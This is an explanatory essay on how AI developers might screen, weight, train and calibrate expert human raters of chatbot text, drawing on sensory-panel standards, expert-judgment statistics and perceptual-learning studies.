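Learning from weak feedback of this kind takes a very long time. Suppose clients improve 60% of the time after one kind of reply and 50% of the time after another. A researcher would need about 390 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A therapist relying on memory, with clients who differ in many other ways, would probably need far more.

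An editor sees how a writer revises a paragraph, and perhaps how reviewers respond to the book. But readers never see the version the editor cut, so nobody finds out whether it was better. A lawyer may learn that a judge rejected an argument, but a case can depend on many things besides the wording of one letter. A badly drafted clause may also stay in a contract for years without causing a dispute.

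Experts lose most of even this feedback when they work as raters. A psychiatrist who rates chatbot replies, as psychiatrists did for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), does not see what happens to a person who receives one. Often a rater's only feedback is a reviewer's correction or a score for agreement with other raters. This feedback is quick and clear, but it teaches the rater to predict what colleagues will say. If the colleagues share a mistake, a rater who picks it up will get a higher agreement score and, like the typhoid doctor, take this as a sign of skill.

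### Does experience carry over?

Expert raters can plausibly do without feedback on the rating task when the text contains the same cues as their normal work and that work gave them good feedback on those cues. An editor who has spent years noticing slack paragraphs, for example, may also notice them when rating text. This is less plausible when experts normally rely on information that the rating screen leaves out, such as a client's face or the rest of a manuscript.

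The cues may also mean something different in AI writing. An editor may have learned to trust fluent prose because it often goes with careful thought in human work, but a chatbot can write just as fluently when the content is wrong.

Political messages offer a direct test of expert judgment because they are short and their effects are known. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 messages on 21 issues would persuade people. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, the professionals did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than chance. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople,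 although every group overestimated the effects. Both studies asked people to predict how an audience would respond, which is harder than noticing a fault in a text. They therefore give more reason to doubt raters who must say whether an answer will persuade or comfort someone than raters who look for clichés.

Experience can make some judgments worse. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* found that expertise made people more accurate at judging high-level competitions but less accurate at judging low-level ones. It proposes that experts become used to near-ideal performances and lose some ability to tell weaker ones apart. A distinguished novelist might therefore be a poor choice to rank a small model's clumsy drafts.

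To test whether practice carries over to judging texts, researchers would need texts whose effects are already known. They could take 200 pairs of replies from recorded therapy sessions in which the clients had said at the time which replies helped them. Experienced therapists, newly qualified ones and laypeople would then pick the more helpful reply in each pair, without feedback. If the experienced therapists averaged 140 correct choices, the new ones 120 and the laypeople 105, years of practice would probably have carried over. If both groups of therapists averaged 120, their schooling would more likely explain their advantage over laypeople than their experience would.

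The researchers would also give some of the therapists the whole transcript up to each reply. If experienced therapists beat new ones only when they have the transcript, they have a real skill that the rating task doesn't let them use, and a developer could then show raters more of the conversation. Repeating the comparison with chatbot replies would test whether cues learned from people also work for chatbots. A client's opinion at the time is only a rough guide to what helped, since a reply can comfort the client without helping with the problem.

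## Choosing raters by what they can do

A developer that wants raters who can recognise tact or slack prose can choose them by credentials, such as a degree or ten years in publishing, or by testing whether they can do it. Credentials are quicker to check, because a test requires someone to collect suitable items and find a way to mark the answers, sometimes without knowing which are right.

### Credentials and performance

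Experts tend to agree about which of them are good, but in *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), their rankings of one another were a poor guide to how well they did. Experts in the study predicted how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. In the workshop data, people's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of it.

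Mark Burgman later told Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, about a five-year experiment with the US intelligence service. Five groups worked on it independently, and he said they all found that the only guide to a person's ability to judge an unknown fact was past performance on similar questions, not experience, publications or status.

Despite these findings, a credential can be a sensible first filter, since the MFA writers who judged AI prose agreed with one another far more than general readers did. The people in Burgman's workshops were all experts already, and a trait that helps someone join a group may be a poor guide to differences within it. Height, for example, helps a person become a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professional scores the most points. The workshop questions also had factual answers, unlike questions about tact.

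### Screening on items with known answers

Food companies have the same problem when they choose tasters. The international standard *Sensory analysis* (ISO 8586, 2023) describes a tasting panel as a "measuring instrument" and distinguishes an expert from an expert sensory assessor. An expert has the knowledge or experience to give a competent opinion, while an expert sensory assessor has demonstrated sensitivity and can make consistent, repeatable assessments. A winemaker with thirty years' experience may be an expert without being an expert sensory assessor.

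One common screening method is the triangle test, which ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2004) describes. An assessor receives three coded samples, knows that two are alike, and has to name the odd one out, guessing if necessary. Someone who only guesses will be right one time in three.

*Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test*, from the UN's food agency (FAO), describes a manufacturer that has changed a recipe and gives three samples to each of 12 assessors. Eight pick the odd one out. If all 12 were guessing, eight or more would be right only 1.9% of the time, so the manufacturer concludes that the two recipes taste different. Seven correct answers would not have been enough, because 12 guessers would get seven or more right 6.6% of the time.

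Some of the eight were probably lucky. If a share d of the assessors detect the difference and the rest guess, then

share correct = d + (1 − d) / 3

Eight out of 12 is two-thirds, so d is one half. About six assessors probably tasted the difference, and two of the other six guessed correctly. To screen a single candidate, the tester repeats the test with different samples. The candidate needs at least 15 correct answers out of 30 sets to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level.

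ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021) extended the method beyond food and drink, but the method needs adapting for text. If two of the three passages are identical, anyone can find the odd one by comparing the words. The developer therefore needs three different passages, only one of which over-explains its characters' feelings. Those passages will also differ in other ways, and a correct answer doesn't show which difference a candidate noticed, so the developer would have to tell candidates what to look for and match the passages for length and subject.

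The 1993 edition of ISO 8586, *Sensory analysis*, gives pass marks for several tests. In one, candidates get to know a set of tastes and smells, then match about twice as many relabelled samples to the originals. Anyone who gets fewer than 80% right should not join the panel. In another, candidates put four strengths of citric acid in order, and fail if they swap more than one neighbouring pair. Selection typically eliminates about half of the recruits, and the standard advises a company that wants a panel of 10 to recruit 40 people and select 20. According to *ISO 8586:2023*, ANSI's summary of the current edition, selectors should consider a candidate's potential rather than current performance. This makes sense for any quality that a beginner could learn to perceive in a month.

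This kind of screening assumes that the answer key is right and that the test items resemble the real work. A writer might add an over-explained feeling to one passage and, without noticing, leave another in the passage meant to be clean. A sharp editor may then pick the supposedly clean passage as the flawed one and lose a mark that a less perceptive candidate gains. The developer can catch some of these mistakes by asking candidates for their reasons, and then correct the key.

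### Weighting experts by how well they know their limits

Roger Cooke developed his classical model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s for estimates of quantities. It gives each expert a weight instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose a developer wants to know what percentage of patients would find each of 50 chatbot replies frightening. The developer has already surveyed patients about ten of the replies and uses those ten as seed questions, which are questions whose answers the developer knows but the experts don't.

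For each reply the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true percentage should fall below the low figure 5% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time, and it should be equally likely to fall on either side of the middle one. The three figures therefore create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how to score an expert's confidence calibration from M seed questions. The analyst first calculates

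2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

where s is the share of true answers that landed in an interval, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the results for all four intervals. The total is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by luck.

If the true answers to ten seed questions fall in an expert's four intervals once, four times, four times and once, the expert has a total of 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, may have counts of three, two, two and three, which give a total of 15 and a score of only about 0.002.

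Experts could also achieve good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model includes a score for informativeness, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's estimates are than an even spread over all possible values. For a percentage, an expert who always answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness, as in this example.

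| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Bolder | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.585 | 41% |
| Overconfident | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0.4% |

The overconfident expert gives by far the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence. The gap between the other two may mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one got four middle figures exactly right. The expert with the four exact figures scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because of how the method counts answers that fall on a boundary.

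Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts gave ranges that were statistically compatible with the true answers. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, the researchers randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each question among its members, 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know.

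The team also set weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted panel in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while calibration was slightly worse. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, the weights were unstable. Seven of the experts each went from having no weight to having all of it, depending on which seed questions the team used.

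The model relies on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones. This can fail when the task changes. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities were related. Likewise, a doctor who can predict how many patients a reply will frighten may be poor at judging whether it is kind. The model also does not suit raters who choose between two answers. Cooke proposed a version for such choices, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seed questions.

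### Testing consistency without an answer key

For many subtle qualities, the developer has no correct answers to check raters against. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They reasoned that a good judge must give different items different scores and the same item the same score each time. A rater could meet the first requirement alone by scoring at random, or the second alone by giving every story a five. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio therefore divides a rater's discrimination between items by their inconsistency.

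Suppose Anna and Ben each score four stories out of ten, then score them again a month later.

| Story | Anna: first, second | Anna: average | Ben: first, second | Ben: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 4, 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 6, 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 6.5 | 5, 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9, 8 | 8.5 | 9, 6 | 7.5 |

A rater's discrimination is the sum of the squared differences between each story's average and the rater's overall average, multiplied by two (the number of scores per story) and divided by three (one less than the number of stories). Anna's overall average is 5.5, and her discrimination is 2 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 3, or 13.3. Ben's overall average is 6, and his discrimination is 2 × (0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 3, or 3.3.

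Inconsistency is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the average for its story, divided by four, which here is the number of stories. Anna's eight scores are each 0.5 from the average, so her inconsistency is 8 × 0.25 / 4, or 0.5. Ben's are each 1.5 away, so his is 8 × 2.25 / 4, or 4.5. Anna's ratio is 13.3 / 0.5, or about 27, and Ben's is 3.3 / 4.5, or about 0.7.

A random scorer would typically have a ratio near 1, so Ben has shown no sign of being able to tell these stories apart. But with only four stories, a random scorer would get a ratio above 6.6 about one time in 20, so a real test should use many more stories.

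Suppose Carla scores the stories by their length. She gives them 3, 5, 7 and 9, and gives the same scores a month later. Her inconsistency is zero, so her ratio is infinite, even though she has not judged the writing at all. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, acknowledge that a high ratio is necessary but not sufficient for being a good judge.

They tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. The correlation between rankings by the ratio and rankings by accuracy was 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at a target. The ratio therefore contains some information about accuracy, but a developer that chose raters by it alone would make many mistakes. Closeness to the group's average answer was a better guide in both experiments, presumably because most participants were reasonably competent.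 The group's average is no longer a safe standard when most people miss the quality.

Even so, the ratio is useful for finding people to exclude. DLG's *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 1* (2017), a German guide to ISO 8586, recommends a similar check in which each taster scores about six samples three times in random order. After checking that the samples did not cause the poor results, the panel leader may exclude tasters who score inconsistently or distinguish poorly between samples. Many of Hodgson's wine judges would probably have failed this check. Repeating items is harder with text than with wine, because raters may recognise a story and remember the score they gave it.

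### Estimating error rates from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how the pattern of agreement between raters can be enough to estimate each rater's error rates, even when nobody knows the right answers.

Suppose an editor and two interns judge whether each of several hundred chatbot replies is condescending. Half of the replies are. The editor is right 90% of the time and each intern 60%, on both kinds of reply, and they make their mistakes independently. The editor and an intern agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 58% of replies (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The interns agree with each other on 52%.

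The developer sees only these agreement rates. But under the same assumptions, any two raters with accuracies a and b satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.16 for the editor with either intern and 0.04 for the two interns. Multiplying the editor's two figures and dividing by the interns' figure gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the editor. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the editor's accuracy is 90%.

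Dawid and Skene's method also works when there are more categories and when raters make some mistakes more often than others. It proceeds in steps:

1. Guess the right answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
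4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can go against the majority. If the editor calls a reply condescending and both interns disagree, the reply is still probably condescending. The editor's verdict multiplies the odds that it is condescending by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and each intern's verdict multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Starting from even odds, that gives 4 to 1.

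The agreement rates would be the same if the editor were right 10% of the time and the interns 40%, so the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. The method also assumes that, for a given true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Raters who share a bias violate the second assumption. Suppose nine novices mistake length for depth and agree with one another 90% of the time, while an expert who can recognise depth agrees with each of them half the time. The formula would give an accuracy of about 95% for every novice and no better than chance for the expert. Adding more novices would make the developer more confident in the mistake, but testing the raters on some items with known answers could reveal it.

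### When the informed are a minority

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way for an informed minority to overrule the majority. Its example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the answers by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally sure.

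The researchers also ask people to predict how others will answer, and choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, because they can see why others would choose Philadelphia. As a result, the correct answer, "no", gets more votes than people predicted on average.

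The same approach could work for a subtle quality. Suppose 35 of 100 raters prefer story A because they notice that story B over-explains its characters' feelings. They predict that 30% of raters will choose A. The other 65 prefer B and predict that 10% will choose A. The average prediction is 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 10, or 17%. A's actual share is higher, at 35%, so A is the surprisingly popular choice even though it lost the vote.

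Prelec and colleagues proved that the method finds the best answer given the available evidence, if people reason ideally and the panel is large enough. They also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always do so. Across 490 questions, their method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

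In another of their studies, professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000. A majority did so only 10% of the time, because each professional knew that expensive works are rare and voted accordingly. The surprisingly popular method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%. But the right answer was a market price, so the result does not show that the method can identify artistic merit.

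The method selects answers, but a developer could also use it to select raters by recording who most often chooses the surprisingly popular answer. This works only if the minority has real information and people's predictions reflect it. A group of raters taught a peculiar convention can produce the same pattern. Suppose 20 out of 100 raters learned to admire paragraphs that end on a long vowel, and know that the others don't care about this. All 20 choose such a paragraph over a clearer one and predict that 20% of raters will do the same. The other 80 choose the clearer paragraph and predict that 5% will choose the one with the long vowel. The average prediction for the long-vowel paragraph is 8%, but 20% choose it, so the method selects it over the clearer one.

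### How AI companies select raters

In 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and scored answers that the candidates wrote. This tested candidates on the work itself, but it treated the researchers' judgments as correct, so a candidate who noticed something the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

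The companies that now supply expert raters, including Mercor, Micro1 and Outlier, receive far more applications. According to the Turkish news site bianet, applicants have a video interview with an AI avatar, which analyses the technical depth of their answers, counts hesitations such as "um", measures words per minute, and treats pace and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. On Reddit, people with PhDs and experience of AI work complain that they can't see why some applicants get contracts and others don't.

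An interview can show that a lawyer knows the law, but it is less likely to show whether the lawyer notices when a letter is needlessly hostile. Fluent speech is also questionable evidence of skill in a job that consists of reading. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the raters are skilled, since a company could reject 99% of applicants at random. Conditions may also change after the interview. One communications expert told bianet that, soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A screening test should therefore give applicants the same amount of time per task as the job does.

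Suppose 10,000 people apply and 500 of them can perceive the quality the developer wants. If the developer chooses 150 applicants through an interview unrelated to that ability, only seven or eight of them will have it. Suppose the developer instead uses a rating test, and 90% of the people with the ability pass it, along with 5% of the others. The test would admit 450 people with the ability and 475 without it, so just under half would have it. Giving those people a second test with new items and the same pass rates would leave 405 with the ability and about 24 without it.

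## Teaching raters to perceive the quality

If screening finds too few people who can already perceive a subtle quality, a developer may have to train others to perceive it. Perceptual learning is psychologists' term for getting better, through practice, at detecting things or telling them apart. Someone who has learned to spot hairline fractures, for example, sees an X-ray differently from a beginner. A teacher can point out the cue to look for, or can have learners judge many examples and tell them immediately whether each judgment was right. Most courses do both.

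### Pointing out the cue

Egg producers want to raise only hens, but a cockerel's comb doesn't appear until about a month after hatching. In the 1920s Japanese specialists discovered how to sex chicks on their first day by looking at a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. Professionals now sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) wanted to know what professional chick sexers were seeing. Irving Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without being able to tell the males from the females. The researchers took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast between a rounded bump in males and a pointed or flat one in females.

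They put this on a single sheet, with directions for finding the bump and drawings of the shapes. Students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks sorted the 18 pictures by intuition and got 60.5% right, then got 84% right after about a minute with the sheet. People who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so a second look at the pictures doesn't explain the gain. Five professionals with an average of 24 years of full-time experience scored 72%.

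The novices had also begun to make the professionals' mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar compared how often each group got each picture right. The correlation between the two groups was .21 before the novices read the sheet and .82 afterwards, which suggests that the novices were now using much the same cue as the professionals and that it misled both groups on the same pictures.

A minute's reading did not make the novices better than professionals at the real job. The pictures came from articles that illustrated rare and difficult types. If the types had appeared as often as they do in ordinary flocks, the professionals would have scored about 84% and the instructed novices about 90%. Professionals also normally squeeze the bump to see how its shape changes, which they can't do with a picture. In one picture, the camera angle made a hollow look like a bulge, and all five professionals got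 it wrong.

The professionals had also had unusually good feedback on the job. They trained on live birds, which experts then checked, and when sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to look at its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Sexers could avoid some of this feedback by calling every doubtful chick male. A rater who gives every doubtful answer a middling score may be doing something similar.

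Farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without finding the cue to a chick's sex. *The art of chicken sexing*, by Horsey, argues that people learn to sort things into categories only if something directs their attention to the right feature. Experts can't always do this in words. When Britain began training aircraft spotters in 1940, the enthusiasts who were already good at it didn't know how they had learned or how to teach others. Carlson could direct attention to the right feature just by circling a place on a picture.

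A developer could try the same method with text, although this is an extrapolation from pictures. Several editors would underline the words that make a story feel over-explained, without having to say why. The developer would then compare the underlined passages and might find that many contain a sentence naming an emotion that a character's actions have just shown. The developer could then write a one-page guide, like the chick sheet, to show raters where to look for such sentences, with good and bad versions side by side.

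Few qualities of text are likely to have a cue as decisive as the chick's. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A second group first read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style, and were right 52% of the time. A third group practised on three texts, with the answer and an explanation after each, and were right 55% of the time, the only statistically significant improvement. The advice was sensible, but it didn't tell readers where in a text to look, and neither repetition nor a factual error is a sure sign of a machine.

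Teaching people a cue can also make them more likely to report it, whether or not it is there. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes pointing out flaws in AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and giving feedback on ten practice faces. Untrained ordinary viewers recognised 31% of the AI faces as fake, and a separate trained group recognised 51%. But part of the difference came from a greater readiness to call any face fake, and the trained group still did no better than chance once the researchers accounted for its mistakes about real faces. Among people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, the rate was 41% without training and 64% with it, and the trained group did better than chance.

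The training helped both groups about equally, so the gap between them remained. If raters of text are similar, a developer should select people with some aptitude before training them. The test after training should include plenty of passages without the flaw, because a rater who has just learned about over-explained feelings may start seeing them where there are none.

### Many examples with immediate feedback

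*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) describes training that gave novices almost no rules. The 142 participants, mostly undergraduates, looked at hip X-rays and pressed a key to say whether each one showed a fracture. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's reading of the image. After a mistake, participants saw the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture.

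Novices who took a test before training got 55.9% right. The researchers trained different groups on between 200 and 1,280 images and tested them on new ones. They estimated by interpolation that the five best novices in a group would match certified radiologists after about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes of practice. To avoid picking people who were just lucky, they chose the top five on the first half of the final test and measured their accuracy on the second half.

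*Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 1,280 images over two days, novices still averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 94% for the experts. There were only five experts, all radiologists, and spotting one kind of fracture is a small part of a radiologist's work. Because of the arrows, we also can't tell from the experiment how much people would have learned from being told only "right" or "wrong".

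Chen and colleagues expected that people would learn faster from difficult images. They selected 62 images that earlier novices had often got wrong and showed each one four times. People who trained on these did worse on the final test than people who had seen 200 randomly chosen images, despite more practice. The researchers suggest that the difficult images were unrepresentative of those in the test. Seeing far fewer different images may also have contributed. Repetition alone did no harm in another comparison, in which people who saw 320 images twice did as well as those who saw 640 once.

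These results suggest that raters of text should practice on the same mix of easy and hard items that they will see in the real work. Beginners probably need to see ordinary good answers as well as the borderline cases that experts find interesting. Reusing practice items would save money, since experts have to label each one, but people remember a story much more easily than an image of a hip, so raters might recall the right answer instead of judging the story again.

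Feedback has also improved judgments of text in at least one experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to tell which was which. A random half learned after each pair whether they were right, but were not told what to look for. They were right 65.1% of the time and improved during the session, while the other half were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve.

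Participants initially tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, they were right less than half the time when they felt most certain. Feedback did not make them more confident on average, but the answers they felt sure of were more often correct. A rater who starts with a wrong idea of good writing may likewise become less accurate as they become more certain.

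The experiment had an answer key because someone had recorded who or what wrote each passage. But learning to recognise GPT-4o's prose does not teach a rater which of two passages is better, and the rater may have to start again when the next model writes differently.

### Learning that carries over

Feedback is useful only if raters can apply what they have learned to new items. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, using a task that novices could not do at all before training. On each trial, participants chose which of two chest X-rays showed a tumour, clicked where they thought it was, and received feedback on both answers. After four days, they could tell cancerous from normal X-rays they had never seen, though far from perfectly. People who trained on 30 cancerous and 30 normal images did as well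 on the new X-rays as people who trained on twice as many images, each shown half as often.

The improvement did not extend to the faintest tumours. Participants identified 66% of the most obvious tumours in new images but only 41% of the subtlest, the same rate at which they called normal images cancerous. A developer who reports only raters' average accuracy could miss the same problem. Training may have taught the raters to detect obvious condescension but not the subtle cases for which the developer wanted experts.

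Sha and colleagues also found that participants had memorised some of the practice images. When the researchers cut out the tumours, participants could still tell which practice images came from cancer patients, perhaps by remembering something irrelevant such as a slightly darker rib cage, but they could not do this with new images. Rising scores on familiar items are therefore poor evidence of learning.

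Even long training may not carry over to new examples. In *Do trained assessors generalize their knowledge to new stimuli?*, Abdi, Valentin and Chollet trained people for two years to describe the flavours of beer. The trained tasters were better than novices at telling apart the beers they had studied, but not new ones, although they did better on a matching task. Similarly, in *Becoming a beer expert* (Abdi, 2015), drinkers who tasted beers from two brewing categories and received feedback learned which category each beer belonged to, but could not classify other beers.

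The tumours may have been easier to generalise from because they had something visible in common. Participants could recognise new tumours in a small patch of the X-ray as long as it included some of the surrounding tissue, so they were probably using the contrast between tumour and tissue. Beers brewed by the same method may have no single taste in common. "Good dialogue" could be more like a brewing category than a tumour. If so, a developer would do better to divide it into narrower qualities and test whether raters can learn each one.

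### When the experts are the answer key

No physical examination can show whether a rater has judged tact or the rhythm of a sentence correctly. Marris and colleagues had a similar difficulty with ultrasound scans of livers, because they had no objective measure of how fatty each liver was. They asked five experts to grade 505 sets of scans from 1 to 7 and treated the average grade as correct. They then dropped 119 sets on which at least one expert was more than a grade away from the average.

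Ninety novices practised grading the remaining livers and saw the experts' grade after each attempt. After 400 attempts over four sessions, their average distance from the experts' grade had fallen by about 0.7 of a grade, with most of the improvement in the first session. Another group practised by choosing which of two livers shown side by side had a given grade. Their distance fell by only about 0.3, but they saw fewer views of each liver, and the final test involved grading rather than comparing. Raters should therefore probably practise the task they will later do, whether that is choosing between two answers or scoring one.

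Neither group reached the experts' level. The better group ended about 0.45 of a grade further from the consensus than each expert was from the average of the other four. The researchers then asked the experts which features they used and marked three of those features on the practice images, with arrows and descriptions. This made no difference. When they questioned the experts further, they learned that the meaning of a feature depended on the image. For instance, if the operator had set the scanner's gain too high, the experts had to take that into account when deciding what else to look at.

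Tact may be similar, since a blunt sentence can hurt someone who is grieving but help someone who has just swallowed bleach. If so, raters would not learn much from a list of tactless phrases. They would need to see many examples and know something about the people asking the questions.

Professional tasting panels also have to teach qualities that nobody can look up. They use reference samples, which are foods or solutions that represent a named quality at a given strength. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, panellists practised the kinds of matching and ordering tasks that panels use to select recruits before they gave scores on a 10-centimetre line, with a reference sample for each end. The training took an hour a week for four months.

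Sometimes the strength of a reference is known independently, because a technician measured out the ingredient, but often the panel decides it. In *A Standardized Aroma Lexicon and Sensory Wheel*, seven tasters of Korean soybean paste trained for about 30 hours, revising the definitions, reference materials and intensity values through discussion until they agreed. This gives the panel a common standard, but one that partly reflects what its members could agree on. In *Can “Functional Sweetener” Context Increase Liking for Cookies Formulated with Alternative Sweeteners?*, panellists received more training if their scores were out of line with the rest of the panel or could not be reproduced.

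This kind of correction can teach people to agree without teaching them to perceive the quality. Suppose a developer trains raters on 200 pairs of replies and tells them each time which reply the experts found more tactful. In 160 of the pairs, that reply is also the longer one. A trainee with no feeling for tact may soon learn to choose the longer reply, which matches the experts' choice 80% of the time, and may sincerely believe that longer replies are more tactful. Group discussion adds another shortcut, since a trainee can wait to hear what the senior person thinks. If the experts' agreement is itself only a convention, like the writing school's preference for long final vowels, even a perceptive trainee will learn the convention.

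The tasting studies don't show that this happened to their panels, but those that checked only agreement don't rule it out. Clark and colleagues found that groups of readers who agreed more with one another were not more accurate, but this is weak evidence because agreement was so low in all their groups.

A better check is to hide the labels on the reference samples. The brandy tasters in *A Study on the Influence of the Use of Sulphur Dioxide* smelled and tasted labelled references, then tried to identify them with the labels hidden and the order changed. They identified "fruity" every time but "toasted" only 20% of the time. Without this test, the panel might have learned to give similar scores for toastedness even though hardly anyone could recognise it.

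A developer could make reference samples for text by having a skilled writer produce five versions of a story, with zero to four over-explained feelings, and asking trainees to put them in order. Tact is harder to add in measured amounts, so the developer could instead use new pairs of replies in which the experts preferred the shorter one. A trainee who always picks the longer reply would get all of these wrong.

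Trainees would find it harder to succeed by copying if they had to underline the words that decided each judgment before seeing anyone else's answer. To check whether trainees have learned a convention rather than the quality itself, the developer could have experts from different backgrounds teach two groups with different examples, then see whether both groups underline the same words in new replies. Calibration sessions, in which raters discuss their scores to agree on a common scale, should come after these tests, because discussion can make it impossible to tell who noticed what.

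## Recording judgments on a common scale

Two editors may find a story equally over-explained, yet one gives it a seven and the other a five. A reward model trained on both scores would learn from a difference that has nothing to do with the story. Developers can reduce this problem by changing how they ask for judgments, training raters to use the scale in the same way (scale calibration), and correcting the scores afterwards.

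### Scores, comparisons, edits and reasons

| Form | Example | What it records well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "Seven out of ten for tact" | How good one item is | What the rater means by seven |
| Comparison | "A is more tactful than B" | Small differences | Whether either item is any good |
| Edit | A rewritten sentence | Where the fault is and how to mend it | Which of several changes mattered |
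| Reason | "The last line repeats what the scene has shown" | Something another person can check | Whatever the rater can't put into words |

An edit also produces a comparison, because the developer has two versions of the same text and can assume the editor prefers the new one. The versions have the same subject and are often similar in length, so those features are less likely to explain the preference. Researchers have collected edits from professional writers for this purpose. But editing takes longer than choosing between two versions, and an editor who thinks a story needs a different structure can't show this by changing a sentence.

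Developers can also combine comparisons with ratings. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters tested its AI model for legal, tax and news work. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks. For each task, they saw two anonymous answers side by side and recorded which they preferred, if either. They also rated each answer separately on qualities such as completeness, using "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

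On legal tasks, they preferred Thomson to each of its five rivals in 54% to 64% of comparisons and preferred the rival in 26% to 33%. This may have been because Thomson's answers were more complete. In separate ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 5.1 to 9.5 points higher than its rivals for completeness but about the same for legal soundness.

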